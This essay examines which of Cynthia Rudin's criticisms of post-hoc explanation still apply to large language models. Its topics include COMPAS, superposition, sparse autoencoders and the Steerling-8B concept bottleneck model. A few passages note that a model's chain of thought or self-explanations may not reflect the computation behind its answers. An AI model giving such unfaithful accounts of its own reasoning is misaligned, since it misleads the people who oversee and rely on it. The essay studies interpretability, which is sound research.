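# Which criticisms of post-hoc explanation still apply to frontier language models

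## What is a post-hoc explanation, and what is it supposed to do?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a machine-learning model's behavior, produced after training by a method that played no part in the model's design. It can be a heat map over an image, a ranking of the words in a text, a simpler model that imitates the original, or a few sentences of prose. People use these explanations because they cannot follow many of the most accurate models directly. Since the late 2010s, people have disputed whether the explanations deserve trust, first for image classifiers and the risk scores that courts and hospitals use, and now for large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

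A black box is a model whose workings people cannot follow. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), this can happen because the model is too complicated for anyone to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. One can occur without the other. COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, but Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight language model, but still have no idea how it arrives at a sentence.

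### A model that people can read

The alternative to explaining a black box is to build an inherently interpretable model, which developers restrict in form so that people can see how it reaches its output. The right restriction depends on the domain. For example, developers may allow only a handful of input variables, or require that a risk estimate never fall as some variable rises.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wrote a program called CORELS that searches for the best short list of if-then rules. They ran it on the records of people in Broward County, Florida, who had received a COMPAS score in 2013 or 2014. This is one of the models it found, in full:

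1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict re-arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict re-arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

Re-arrest here means a new criminal charge within two years of the COMPAS assessment. The first rule that fits a person determines the prediction. A 22-year-old woman with two prior offenses fits the second rule, so the prediction is re-arrest. A 30-year-old man with three prior offenses fits none of the rules before the last line, so the prediction is no re-arrest, but one more offense would reverse it. The predictions use no other information, so a lawyer could check a client's prediction by hand, or argue that a court should not use age.

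CORELS chooses a list by minimizing the share of people it misclassifies plus a small penalty for each rule. In the main experiments the penalty was 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce the error by at least half a percentage point. The program proves that no other list built from the same conditions does better on the training data. Using 6,907 records, Angelino and colleagues repeatedly held back a tenth of the people for testing. Lists almost identical to the one above, with slightly different age bands, classified 66.5 percent of them correctly on average, compared with 66.0 percent for COMPAS. When the researchers included race as a variable, none of the optimal lists used it.

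Neither score is impressive. About 46 percent of the people in the data faced a new charge, so always predicting no re-arrest would have been right 54 percent of the time. Rudin also co-wrote the CORELS paper, so this example comes from a critic's own work, though the code and data are public. Still, the comparison showed that on this task a secret tool with more than 130 inputs was no more accurate than a few lines that anyone can read.

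The Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a language model called Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026). Parameters, most of which researchers call weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Someone who read one every second would need almost 89,000 years to finish and would learn very little, because a single weight does not correspond to a rule.

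### What an explanation has to get right

People want explanations of such models for several reasons. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods and let them name more than one goal. Twenty wanted to understand patterns in data, twenty to increase trust, eighteen to debug a model and three to comply with regulations. The sample is small, but these goals can require different kinds of explanation. An engineer debugging a model needs to know what it really did, while a company that wants customers' trust could manage with an account that merely sounds right.

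Most of the field now describes that difference using terms from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the way the model produced its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations and attached to a classifier will learn to produce the sort of reason a human would give, but nothing ties that reason to the classifier's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a defendant's risk score and believes it describes the model's reasoning.

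An explanation can help people without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented heat map that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted content words more sensible, rely on the model more when they see them, and make better decisions. But the map doesn't show which words the model used. Asking people to rate explanations doesn't test faithfulness either, because anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the computation would not need the explanation.

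Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same standard to models that their makers call inherently interpretable, because that label is a claim that needs checking. They think it is pointless to ask simply whether a method is faithful, since every explanation simplifies and some inputs will always expose a mismatch. They ask instead whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or kind of input. Researchers have not settled how to measure this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only test it indirectly and the results vary with the task and the model. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, eight of the 34 respondents either had not checked faithfulness or had assumed it.

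### Where the dispute came from

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, helped make explainable AI an organized field. It drew up a program in 2015, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. Gunning presented the program to prospective research teams in August 2016, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, and work ran from May 2017 to 2021. The program was intended to help people who receive a system's advice. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the example of an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a system has recommended some activity for investigation. The explanation should give the analyst appropriate trust in the system, which includes knowing when to ignore the recommendation.

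The program's best-known image is a chart that ranks deep learning highest for performance and lowest for explainability, and decision trees the reverse. Gunning and Aha call the chart notional, meaning that it doesn't plot measurements. DARPA planned three strategies to escape this trade-off: altering deep networks to learn more explainable representations, building interpretable models, and inferring an approximate model, called a surrogate model, from a black box's inputs and outputs. LIME, a popular method from 2016, fits a surrogate model around a single input by varying the input and recording how the output changes. Grad-CAM, another popular method, produces saliency maps, which color the regions of an image that most influenced a classifier's output.

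*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the program made such post-hoc methods mainstream and left interpretable designs as an afterthought. That may describe what the field did, but it is slightly unfair to DARPA's plan, which listed interpretable models as a strategy in their own right. The European Union's data protection regulation, adopted in 2016, added commercial pressure because many companies read it as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

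Rudin replied to this wave in a 2019 journal paper. She argued that people who make high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead, and gave examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision.

### Inside a language model

Judging whether the reply applies to language models requires some knowledge of how they work. Nearly all of them are transformers, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes in a form suited to analyzing their parts. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. After the final layer, another table converts the vector at the last position into a score for every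 possible next token. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. In "Maria gave Tom the keys because he", attention can carry information from the position of "Tom" to the position of "he". The attention block computes a weight for each earlier token, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to the weights, and adds the mixture at the current position. The MLP block multiplies the vector at each position by one grid of weights to get a value for each of many units, called neurons. It then suppresses most of the negative values and multiplies the result by a second grid.

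Both blocks add their output to the incoming vector instead of overwriting it. The result, called the residual stream, is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all blocks so far, and every later block starts from it. Recent models vary the details. For example, Kimi's announcement of K3 lists the company's own versions of both attention and the residual connections.

An activation is the vector that the network holds at one layer and one position while it processes an input. Every prompt produces new activations, while the weights stay the same. When researchers look inside a language model, they are usually trying to work out what its activations mean.

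The obvious way to begin would be to find out what each neuron stands for. It rarely works, because one neuron often serves many unrelated concepts. In one small language model, a single neuron was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation for this is superposition: networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of a neuron of its own. Researchers call such a direction a feature. An activation is then a weighted sum,

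x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …,

where each W is the direction of one feature and each x is the strength with which that feature is present. A direction usually slants across many neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using a network small enough to draw. They trained it to pass five features of unequal importance through two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and lost the others. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

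Features arranged this way interfere with each other. Neighboring corners of a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature present at strength 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 on each neighbor. The network can filter out these small errors as long as few features are present at once. Spaces with more dimensions can fit far more features with little interference, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

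Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks, but later work made it more credible that some would. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

A label such as "Hebrew text" is only a hypothesis about what a feature does. Researchers test it with interventions, in which they change an input or an activation and see what changes downstream. If an explanation attributes a film review's positive rating to the word "superb", they can delete the word and run the model again. Inside the network, they can set a feature to zero (ablation) or paste in an activation from a different prompt (activation patching). *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) calls for this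 kind of check on a new method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. A description of a model as deciding to soften bad news needs to yield predictions that an intervention could prove wrong, even if it sounds right.

Plausibility may still be a clue to faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching to score the faithfulness of explanations that language models wrote, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade their plausibility. The two scores tended to rise together on both datasets compared, but the paper urges caution because the sample was small.

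### Four kinds of explanation for language models

Four kinds of post-hoc explanation matter most for today's language models:

- Input attributions give each part of the input, such as a token, a score for how much it mattered to the output.
- Sparse-autoencoder features are directions in activation space that a second, small network learns and that researchers then label with concepts.
- Attribution graphs are diagrams, each for a single prompt, of which features raised or lowered which others and the output, in a partial imitation of the model.
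- Self-explanations are accounts that a language model gives, in words, of its own answer or internal state.

"Post-hoc" means after training, not after the answer, so the term can cover chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, count chain of thought as post-hoc, along with attributions, sparse autoencoders and the analysis of internal computations. They mainly criticize methods presented as useful to developers, users or regulators, and they exempt research on model internals whose main purpose is scientific understanding.

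## Which criticisms depend on the kind of model being explained?

In her 2019 paper, Rudin makes five objections to explaining black boxes and proposes a rule for regulators. Some of her arguments depend on a premise about the model or its data that can be false for a language model. Others depend only on how people make explanations or on who has access to the model.

### Arguments that need a readable rival

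Rudin first rejects the belief that a readable model must be less accurate. She calls it a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful variables, such as a table with columns for age, debt and prior offenses. On such data, she argues, a short list of rules usually does about as well as a neural network. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Reading the models and then correcting the data helped far more than switching algorithms. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition asking entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Rudin's group entered a readable model instead, lost no accuracy and won a prize.

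Rudin also argues from theory that limited data often allow many different models to fit about equally well. The set of these models, called the Rashomon set, probably includes a simple one if it is large. Rudin suspects that these sets are often large, because very different methods so often perform about equally well.

Interpretable models and neural networks do not perform equally well on language. A general-purpose language model takes in raw text, and a token is not a meaningful variable in the way that age is. The token "charge" can refer to a price, an accusation or a battery, depending on the words around it. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) say that most methods perform similarly when the variables have an inherent meaning, but they suggest a neural network for raw data such as pixels and acknowledge that neural networks have set records on language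 benchmarks.

Rudin's case for sparse models, which have few terms, has the same problem. She cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. The Broward County rule list has three variables, which is within that limit. But a prompt can contain thousands of tokens, and no one could keep track of how they all interact.

But Rudin never proposed sparsity as a test for every model, and she says counting pixels makes no sense for images. She helped build a neural network that compares parts of a photo with parts of training images, such as a bird's head with the head of a typical clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a label. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks her team started from. The failure of the structured-data premise therefore doesn't prove that a readable language model is impossible, but someone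 would first have to define "readable" for a language model.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, wrote in 2026 that large language models "lack known interpretable-by-design formulations" and that post-hoc methods are often the only tools available for understanding them. They still prefer interpretable models where feasible. Rudin went further that August in an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), saying that researchers have no idea how to make language models interpretable because they don't know what interpretability means for these models. That is a large concession from the best-known critic of post-hoc explanation. But some researchers are already training language models to be interpretable, as in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026).

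The concession also limits her proposed rule. Rudin suggested that, for certain high-stakes decisions, regulators could forbid a black box wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. No known interpretable model can draft a contract and then debug a program, so the rule would not apply to a language model used for such work. It could still apply to other uses, such as when a bank pastes an applicant's income, debts and repayment history into a prompt and asks for the risk of default. Those data are structured, and a simple scoring system might predict default just as well. Rudin's weaker proposal, that companies selling black boxes must report how accurate interpretable methods are, would help reveal such cases.

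### Matching the outputs with the wrong variables

Rudin's other objections don't depend on whether an interpretable model is available as an alternative. One is that a surrogate model can reproduce a black box's outputs while using different variables. Her main example is an analysis of COMPAS by the news organization ProPublica.

In 2016 ProPublica obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the Broward County sheriff. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the company labels anything above 4 as medium or high risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability, fitted to 6,172 defendants. It predicted who would get a medium or high score from these inputs:

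- race and sex
- age, in three bands (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45)
- number of prior offenses
- whether the charge was a misdemeanor
- whether police arrested the person again within two years.

The weight for being Black was 0.477, which was statistically significant. Under the published weights, a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offenses and no later arrest has about an 18 percent chance of a medium or high score. An otherwise identical Black man has a 26 percent chance. ProPublica's claim that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score, other things being equal, comes from the ratio of these two chances.

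ProPublica wrote that this test had "isolated the effect of race", but it also reported that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the scores. If race affected the scores, it did so through the answers to those questions.

In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) suspected that the regression had handled age badly. In the company's published formula, the score falls by a constant amount for each year of age, and only age and age at first arrest can lower it. So the lowest scores at each age should belong to people with no earlier record, and those scores should form a straight line when plotted against age.

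The lowest COMPAS scores fall more slowly as age increases, by about 0.056 points a year until age 33, 0.033 until about 50, and 0.021 after that. ProPublica's age bands miss this curve. For instance, they group people aged 26 and 44 together, although age alone separates their COMPAS scores by more than half a point on the underlying scale. Race and age are correlated in the data, so the race variable could pick up some of the effect of age that the bands missed.

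To check this, the researchers subtracted their estimate of the age effect from each score. They then used four machine-learning methods to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. With each method, removing race increased the error by only 2 to 3 percent. ProPublica's surrogate was therefore not enough to show that COMPAS depends on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

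The new analysis also could not establish that the score doesn't depend on race. Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers to the 22 questions about work, education and drug use, which might be correlated with race, and they could not explain much of what remained of the scores after removing age. Their reconstruction is also a model fitted from the outside, and they call its conclusion a hypothesis. The company, Northpointe, replied that its published formula was only an informal description that did not cover transformations of the variables. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this reply as a sign that they had been right about age.

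One of ProPublica's findings doesn't rely on a surrogate model. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black people as medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white people. Rudin and her co-authors dispute whether that gap shows unfairness, but it is a count of outputs, so measuring it doesn't depend on how COMPAS works inside.

The surrogate problem arises whenever inputs are correlated, and words are heavily correlated. A film review that contains "superb" usually contains other praise. A surrogate could attribute the prediction entirely to "superb" when the original model relied on "I would watch it again".

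### When researchers can change something and look again

ProPublica had only the scores of real people and could not resubmit a questionnaire with one answer changed. But anyone who can send prompts to a language model can take a thousand loan applications, change only the applicant's stated race, and count how many of the model's answers change. Because the rest of each application stays the same, correlations between race and other factors, such as age, can't mislead them.

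People who have the weights can also intervene on activations, which tests the original model instead of an imitation. Rudin's objection is much weaker against an explanation that has passed such tests, although several different explanations may pass the same tests.

Access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a better explanation. In *Pando* (2026), researchers chose decision trees and trained language models to follow them, so they knew the correct explanation of each model's behavior. They then compared how well they could predict that behavior by using methods that examine the model's internals and by simply questioning the model. Most of the internal methods failed, and when the models explained themselves faithfully, questioning them worked at least as well as every internal method.

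### Must every explanation be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations of any black box "must be wrong", because an explanation completely faithful to the original model would equal that model, and nobody would need the original.

Rudin's argument that an explanation must be wrong somewhere depends on her definition of an explanation as a separate model that replicates most of a black box's behavior. For explanations of that kind, the argument is nearly right. The exception is that a readable surrogate could in principle match a black box everywhere, since two programs can give identical outputs by different steps. But then the black box was unnecessary, which is Rudin's larger point. If a model has no readable equivalent, any readable surrogate for the whole of it must be wrong somewhere. As far as anyone knows, language models have no readable equivalent.

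But an explanation can leave things out without being wrong. For the Broward County rule list, the statement "Anyone with more than three prior offenses gets a prediction of re-arrest" omits most of the list but is always true. Similarly, Rudin points out that the COMPAS score ignores how serious the current charge is, and a judge can use that fact without knowing the rest of the formula. Rudin also describes loan models with hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. A rejected applicant needs to see only one condition that applied.

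A partial description can therefore escape the argument if it states its scope clearly enough for readers to tell whether a new case falls within it, and if someone has tested the claim there. For example, "Ablating this feature turned French answers into English in 480 of 500 prompts about geography" would meet these conditions, but "This feature mostly handles French" would not, because almost any failure is compatible with "mostly". Moshkovitz and colleagues accept explanations of limited scope. They ask that an explanation be verifiably consistent with the model "or with the specific behavioral property it targets", and warn that a correct explanation may still be too coarse to be useful.

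Explanations based on a model's internals cover only part of its behavior. A well-tested account of how a model translates geography questions provides no assurance about how it handles medical ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) treats Rudin's line of argument as significant and says that existing methods for studying the internals offer only partial explanations of relatively simple processes, but it still considers those methods indispensable.

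### Ninety percent agreement

Rudin gives the example of a surrogate that agrees with a black box 90 percent of the time. She says that because its explanations are wrong the other 10 percent of the time, people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

Suppose the two models score 1,000 defendants and disagree about 100 of them. Anyone with both sets of predictions can see which 100. The other 900 are harder to assess, because the surrogate may have reached the same predictions from different variables. The share of correct explanations could therefore be much lower than the 90 percent agreement on outputs, so in this respect her example is too generous to surrogates.

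A language model produces a long series of outputs, and each one is a new chance to disagree. Suppose a surrogate chooses the same next token as the original 90 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it matches 20 tokens in a row, roughly a sentence, is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 percent. To match 20 tokens in a row 90 percent of the time, it would have to agree on 99.5 percent of individual tokens. For an answer of 500 tokens, the requirement rises to 99.98 percent.

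Real errors are unlikely to be independent. The surrogate could match as many as 90 percent of passages perfectly if the errors all fell in a few difficult passages, or none if every 20-token passage contained exactly two errors. Exact agreement is also a crude measure, since writing "big" for "large" counts as much against the surrogate as dropping "not".

### What an explanation leaves out, and what it adds

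Even an accurate surrogate or heat map may give too little information to explain a prediction. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photo of a dog, one marking the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same, so a viewer can see which part of the photo mattered but not why it led to one label over the other. Rudin complains that researchers tend to publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

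A single photo can't show how common this is, but any method that records only how much each part of the input mattered leaves out how the model used those parts. Given the prompt "What is 12 times 15?", a token attribution might highlight the two numbers and the word "times". It could look the same whether the model multiplied the numbers or recalled the answer from its training data. Such maps are still useful because, according to Rudin and Carlson, they sometimes show that a network misclassified an object by relying on the wrong part of the image.

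Developers who explain a black box with a surrogate have two models to troubleshoot, which Rudin and Carlson call "double trouble". This criticism fits sparse autoencoders well, because when a feature behaves strangely, the fault could lie in the autoencoder or in the language model. Deleting a word from a prompt and running the model again adds no second model. Self-explanations don't add one either, but they add another output to check.

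The extra work can be worthwhile. Rudin describes a neural network for chest x-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the images. The word indicates the type of x-ray machine, not the patient's condition. The researchers caught the problem, but Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have made it impossible to miss.

### Secrecy and the use of scores

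Rudin's complaint about secrecy applies to any closed model, even a four-line rule list. Rudin and colleagues point out in their reply to Northpointe that people in Wisconsin with a COMPAS score are notified that the calculation is proprietary, but not told how it produced their score.

Outsiders are slightly better off with a closed language model because they can usually send it prompts. But unless the company grants them access, they can't ablate anything inside the model or test the company's claims about its sparse-autoencoder features or attribution graphs. Publishing the weights would solve this problem, but it wouldn't make the model any easier to interpret.

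Two further complaints come from how courts use risk scores. The first is that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves without knowing how many points it should be worth. A language model's user can type the missing fact into the prompt, but still won't know how much it affected the answer. The second is that people enter the COMPAS answers by hand and make mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, 73 percent of questionnaires contain at least one. Most prompts don't depend on a form like this, although documents that users paste in can also contain errors.

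| Claim | Premise | Does the premise concern the model class? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable models are as accurate as black boxes | The data are structured, with meaningful variables | Yes. It fails for general-purpose language models but may hold for narrow uses. |
| A good model is small enough to keep in mind | A few terms are enough for the task | Yes. It fails for general-purpose language models. |
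| Regulators could ban black boxes that have an equally accurate readable rival | Such a rival exists | Yes. Nobody knows of one for general use. |
| An explanation can match outputs while using different variables | Inputs are correlated | No. Interventions can reduce the problem. |
| Explanations must be wrong | The explanation replaces the whole of a model that has no readable equivalent | Partly. It holds for language models, but partial descriptions with a stated scope escape it. |
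| Agreement of 90 percent is not enough | The explanation is a surrogate | No. Long outputs make agreement harder. |
| An explanation can leave out how the model uses information | The method records only how much each input mattered | No |
| Developers must troubleshoot two models | The method adds a second model | No. It depends on the method. |
| Outsiders can't check a secret model | The owner withholds it | No |
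| Users can't easily add outside facts to a score | The inputs are fixed and their weights unknown | Partly. Prompts accept new facts, but the weights remain unknown. |
| Complicated scores invite clerical errors | People enter many answers by hand | No. It depends on how the data are collected. |

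## Can an interpretable model replace a frontier language model?

Rudin's proposed ban on black boxes would start to apply to general-purpose language models if someone built an interpretable one that performed as well. The most ambitious attempt so far is Steerling-8B, an 8.4-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup. The company's chief executive, Julius Adebayo, led a well-known 2018 test of saliency maps, and Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* traces Steerling-8B to that work. Guide Labs released the model in February 2026 and a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June.

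### Labeling the training data

Guide Labs wanted the model to learn concepts that already had names, so it needed a list of them before training. It cut 6.6 million documents into about 44 million short passages and had an existing language model tag each passage with words or phrases. Software then grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. This produced a list of 33,732 concepts, each with a name and a one-sentence description. The training data came to 1.2 trillion tokens for the main run and 150 billion for a second stage, and a smaller model marked which concepts appear in each passage of it.

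The company also had people check the names. For 100 concepts, nine annotators saw the words most typical of each concept's passages, without its name. They judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55 percent of their ratings and were mostly noise in 17 percent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, the machine-written names scored 3.98 out of 5 for fit, and names written by people scored 3.50. The study was small, but it suggests that the names describe the labeled text reasonably well. It doesn't show whether they also describe what the model computes.

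### Splitting a score into concepts

Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before the table that turns the last vector into token scores, called logits. Small networks read the vector and assign each concept a strength between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned direction, which the layer multiplies by that strength. The vector is then a sum of three parts:

vector = labeled concepts + unlabeled concepts + residual.

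The 101,196 unlabeled concepts are unnamed directions the model learned to capture what the labeled concepts miss. The residual is whatever neither group reproduces, and is unrelated to the residual stream. After the second training stage, only the 32 strongest labeled concepts and the 128 strongest unlabeled ones contribute at each position.

The final table only multiplies and adds, so each logit splits into the same parts. Suppose a text reads "The central bank raised its" and the model has to choose between "rates" and "flag". All the numbers here are invented:

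| Part of the vector | Strength | Contribution to "rates" | Contribution to "flag" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled concept: monetary policy | 0.9 | 0.9 × 4.0 = 3.6 | 0.9 × (−1.0) = −0.9 |
| Labeled concept: news style | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 |
| An unlabeled concept | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Residual | | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| Logit | | 5.6 | 1.5 |

A gap of 4.1 between the two logits makes "rates" about 60 times (e⁴·¹) as likely as "flag". Setting "monetary policy" to zero and leaving the other rows alone changes the logits to 2.0 for "rates" and 2.4 for "flag", which makes "flag" about 1.5 times as likely as "rates". Anyone can work this out from the table, and the real computation would give exactly the same answer.

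The parts always add up exactly to the original vector because Guide Labs defines the residual as that vector minus the concepts. Someone could pick 160 random directions in any language model, define a residual the same way and get an equally exact split. The split is informative only if the concepts account for most of the score and their names are right.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that, after the second training stage, concepts supply 87.6 percent of the total size of the contributions. In the invented example, the figure for "rates" would be 4.9 out of 5.6, or 87.5 percent. But this measure counts labeled and unlabeled concepts together, so a high value doesn't mean that labeled concepts explain the output.

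### What it means to remove a word

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, it learns to predict randomly chosen tokens that have been replaced with a mask token. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks, fills them in one at a time, then moves on to the next block.

Training a model on text with missing words helps with input attribution. To find out how much the word "central" mattered, a researcher can replace it with a mask, which the model has handled throughout its training, and see how the logit for "rates" changes. Most language models, however, have only learned to continue complete text, so if a researcher replaces a word with zeros or a padding token, the output may change simply because the input is unfamiliar.

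Guide Labs uses a more complicated method called integrated gradients. It moves a token's vector from the mask to the real token in small steps and adds up how the logit responds. The company says the model was trained on the states along this path, but that seems overstated, because the training inputs contained whole masks and whole tokens, not mixtures of the two. Masking the word and running the model again avoids this problem.

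### Agreement and validity

Guide Labs sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. Agreement means that the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, within a stated tolerance. Validity means that the intervention puts the model in a state that its training covered. The company uses these conditions to explain why common post-hoc methods offer no guarantee:

| Method | Condition at risk | Why |
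|---|---|---|
| Probe (a simple classifier that reads a concept from activations) | Agreement | The information may be present without the model using it. |
| Sparse autoencoder | Agreement | A feature may help rebuild an activation without playing the matching role in the computation. |
| Gradient-based attribution | Agreement | A tiny change to a word can have a different effect from removing it. |
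| Attribution by deleting or replacing words | Validity | The model never learned to treat the replacement as missing information. |
| Chain of thought | Agreement | Training doesn't tie the written reasoning to the computation behind the answer. |

The table gives reasons to doubt the methods but no evidence that each one fails, and Guide Labs accepts that any of them could succeed. Researchers can also test agreement in an ordinary model, for example by ablating a sparse-autoencoder feature. The conditions are therefore useful for ordinary models as well as for models like Steerling-8B, which must also meet them.

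Guide Labs steers the model by adding a concept's direction to the activations at several layers before the concept layer. After the main training run, this had no effect for some of the rarer concepts, however strongly the researchers steered. Guide Labs attributed this to not having added such directions during training, which makes it a failure of the company's own validity condition.

It then included steering in the second training stage. A language model graded the results on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average score for how clearly the concept appeared rose from 1.07 to 1.25, and its score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Before this extra training, describing the concept in the prompt had already produced text with a quality score of 1.59.

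### What stays hidden

The concept layer shows how the last vector becomes a set of logits, but not how the 32 layers before it produced that vector. Guide Labs acknowledges that its notion of interpretability "does not mean total mechanistic transparency". If the model correctly answers "What is 12 times 15?", a concept such as "arithmetic" could raise the scores of numbers in general, but something else has to score 180 above 170. Most of the labeled concepts describe topics, so the difference would probably come from an unlabeled concept or the residual.

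The residual matters for accuracy. When the researchers removed it from a smaller model, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, fell from about 36 to 31 percent, so they kept it. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* nevertheless describes a layer that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts".

The unlabeled concepts need interpreting after training. *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (Guide Labs, 2026) reports finding some for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. Interpreting them is post-hoc explanation, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary. A LessWrong discussion of *Steerling-8B* compared the design to a sparse autoencoder placed just before the output, and warned that its concepts might look interpretable without driving the model's decisions.

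### When a concept carries more than its name

Even a labeled concept can mislead. Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model, a type of model that researchers first built for classification. For example, a bird classifier might predict "red wings" and "long beak", then choose a species from those predictions alone. Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information that its label doesn't. A "sports" concept might have strength 0.71 in texts about women and 0.74 in texts about men, and later steps could use the difference. The contribution of "sports" to each logit would still be calculated correctly, but the label wouldn't show that it partly reflected gender.

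*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a design that rounds each concept to yes or no, which removes the information hidden in the decimals. But *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that accuracy can drop substantially when a model has to rely on its concepts alone. Leakage also interferes with corrections. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a person who sets a leaky concept to its true value may make the prediction worse, because the edit erases the hidden information.

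*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by retraining an image classifier after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels no longer carry information about the picture. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 10 percent with ten classes. Any higher accuracy is leakage. One existing design with continuous concept values leaked strongly, while the paper's new design showed no sign of leakage.

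Guide Labs tried to limit leakage by sometimes feeding the output table the correct labels instead of the model's own concept strengths. It phased this out by the end of the second stage because correct labels aren't available when the model is in use. None of the company's four interpretability measures is a shuffled-label test. Repeating the full training run would be expensive, but the company could try the test on one of its smaller models. Leakage is worth checking for because *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) cites work in which learning concepts and the main task together caused significant leakage, and Steerling-8B learns them together.

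### An outside test on medical cases

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether people could use the concepts to correct mistakes. They gave Steerling-8B descriptions of patients and asked it to identify those who needed urgent help. The model identified 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician. For each case, they then chose the 20 labeled concepts most associated with that kind of danger and changed their strengths.

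Turning the concepts off worked best of these settings, which is odd if they represented danger. It corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Turning off randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, a result that was not statistically different from turning off the original concepts.

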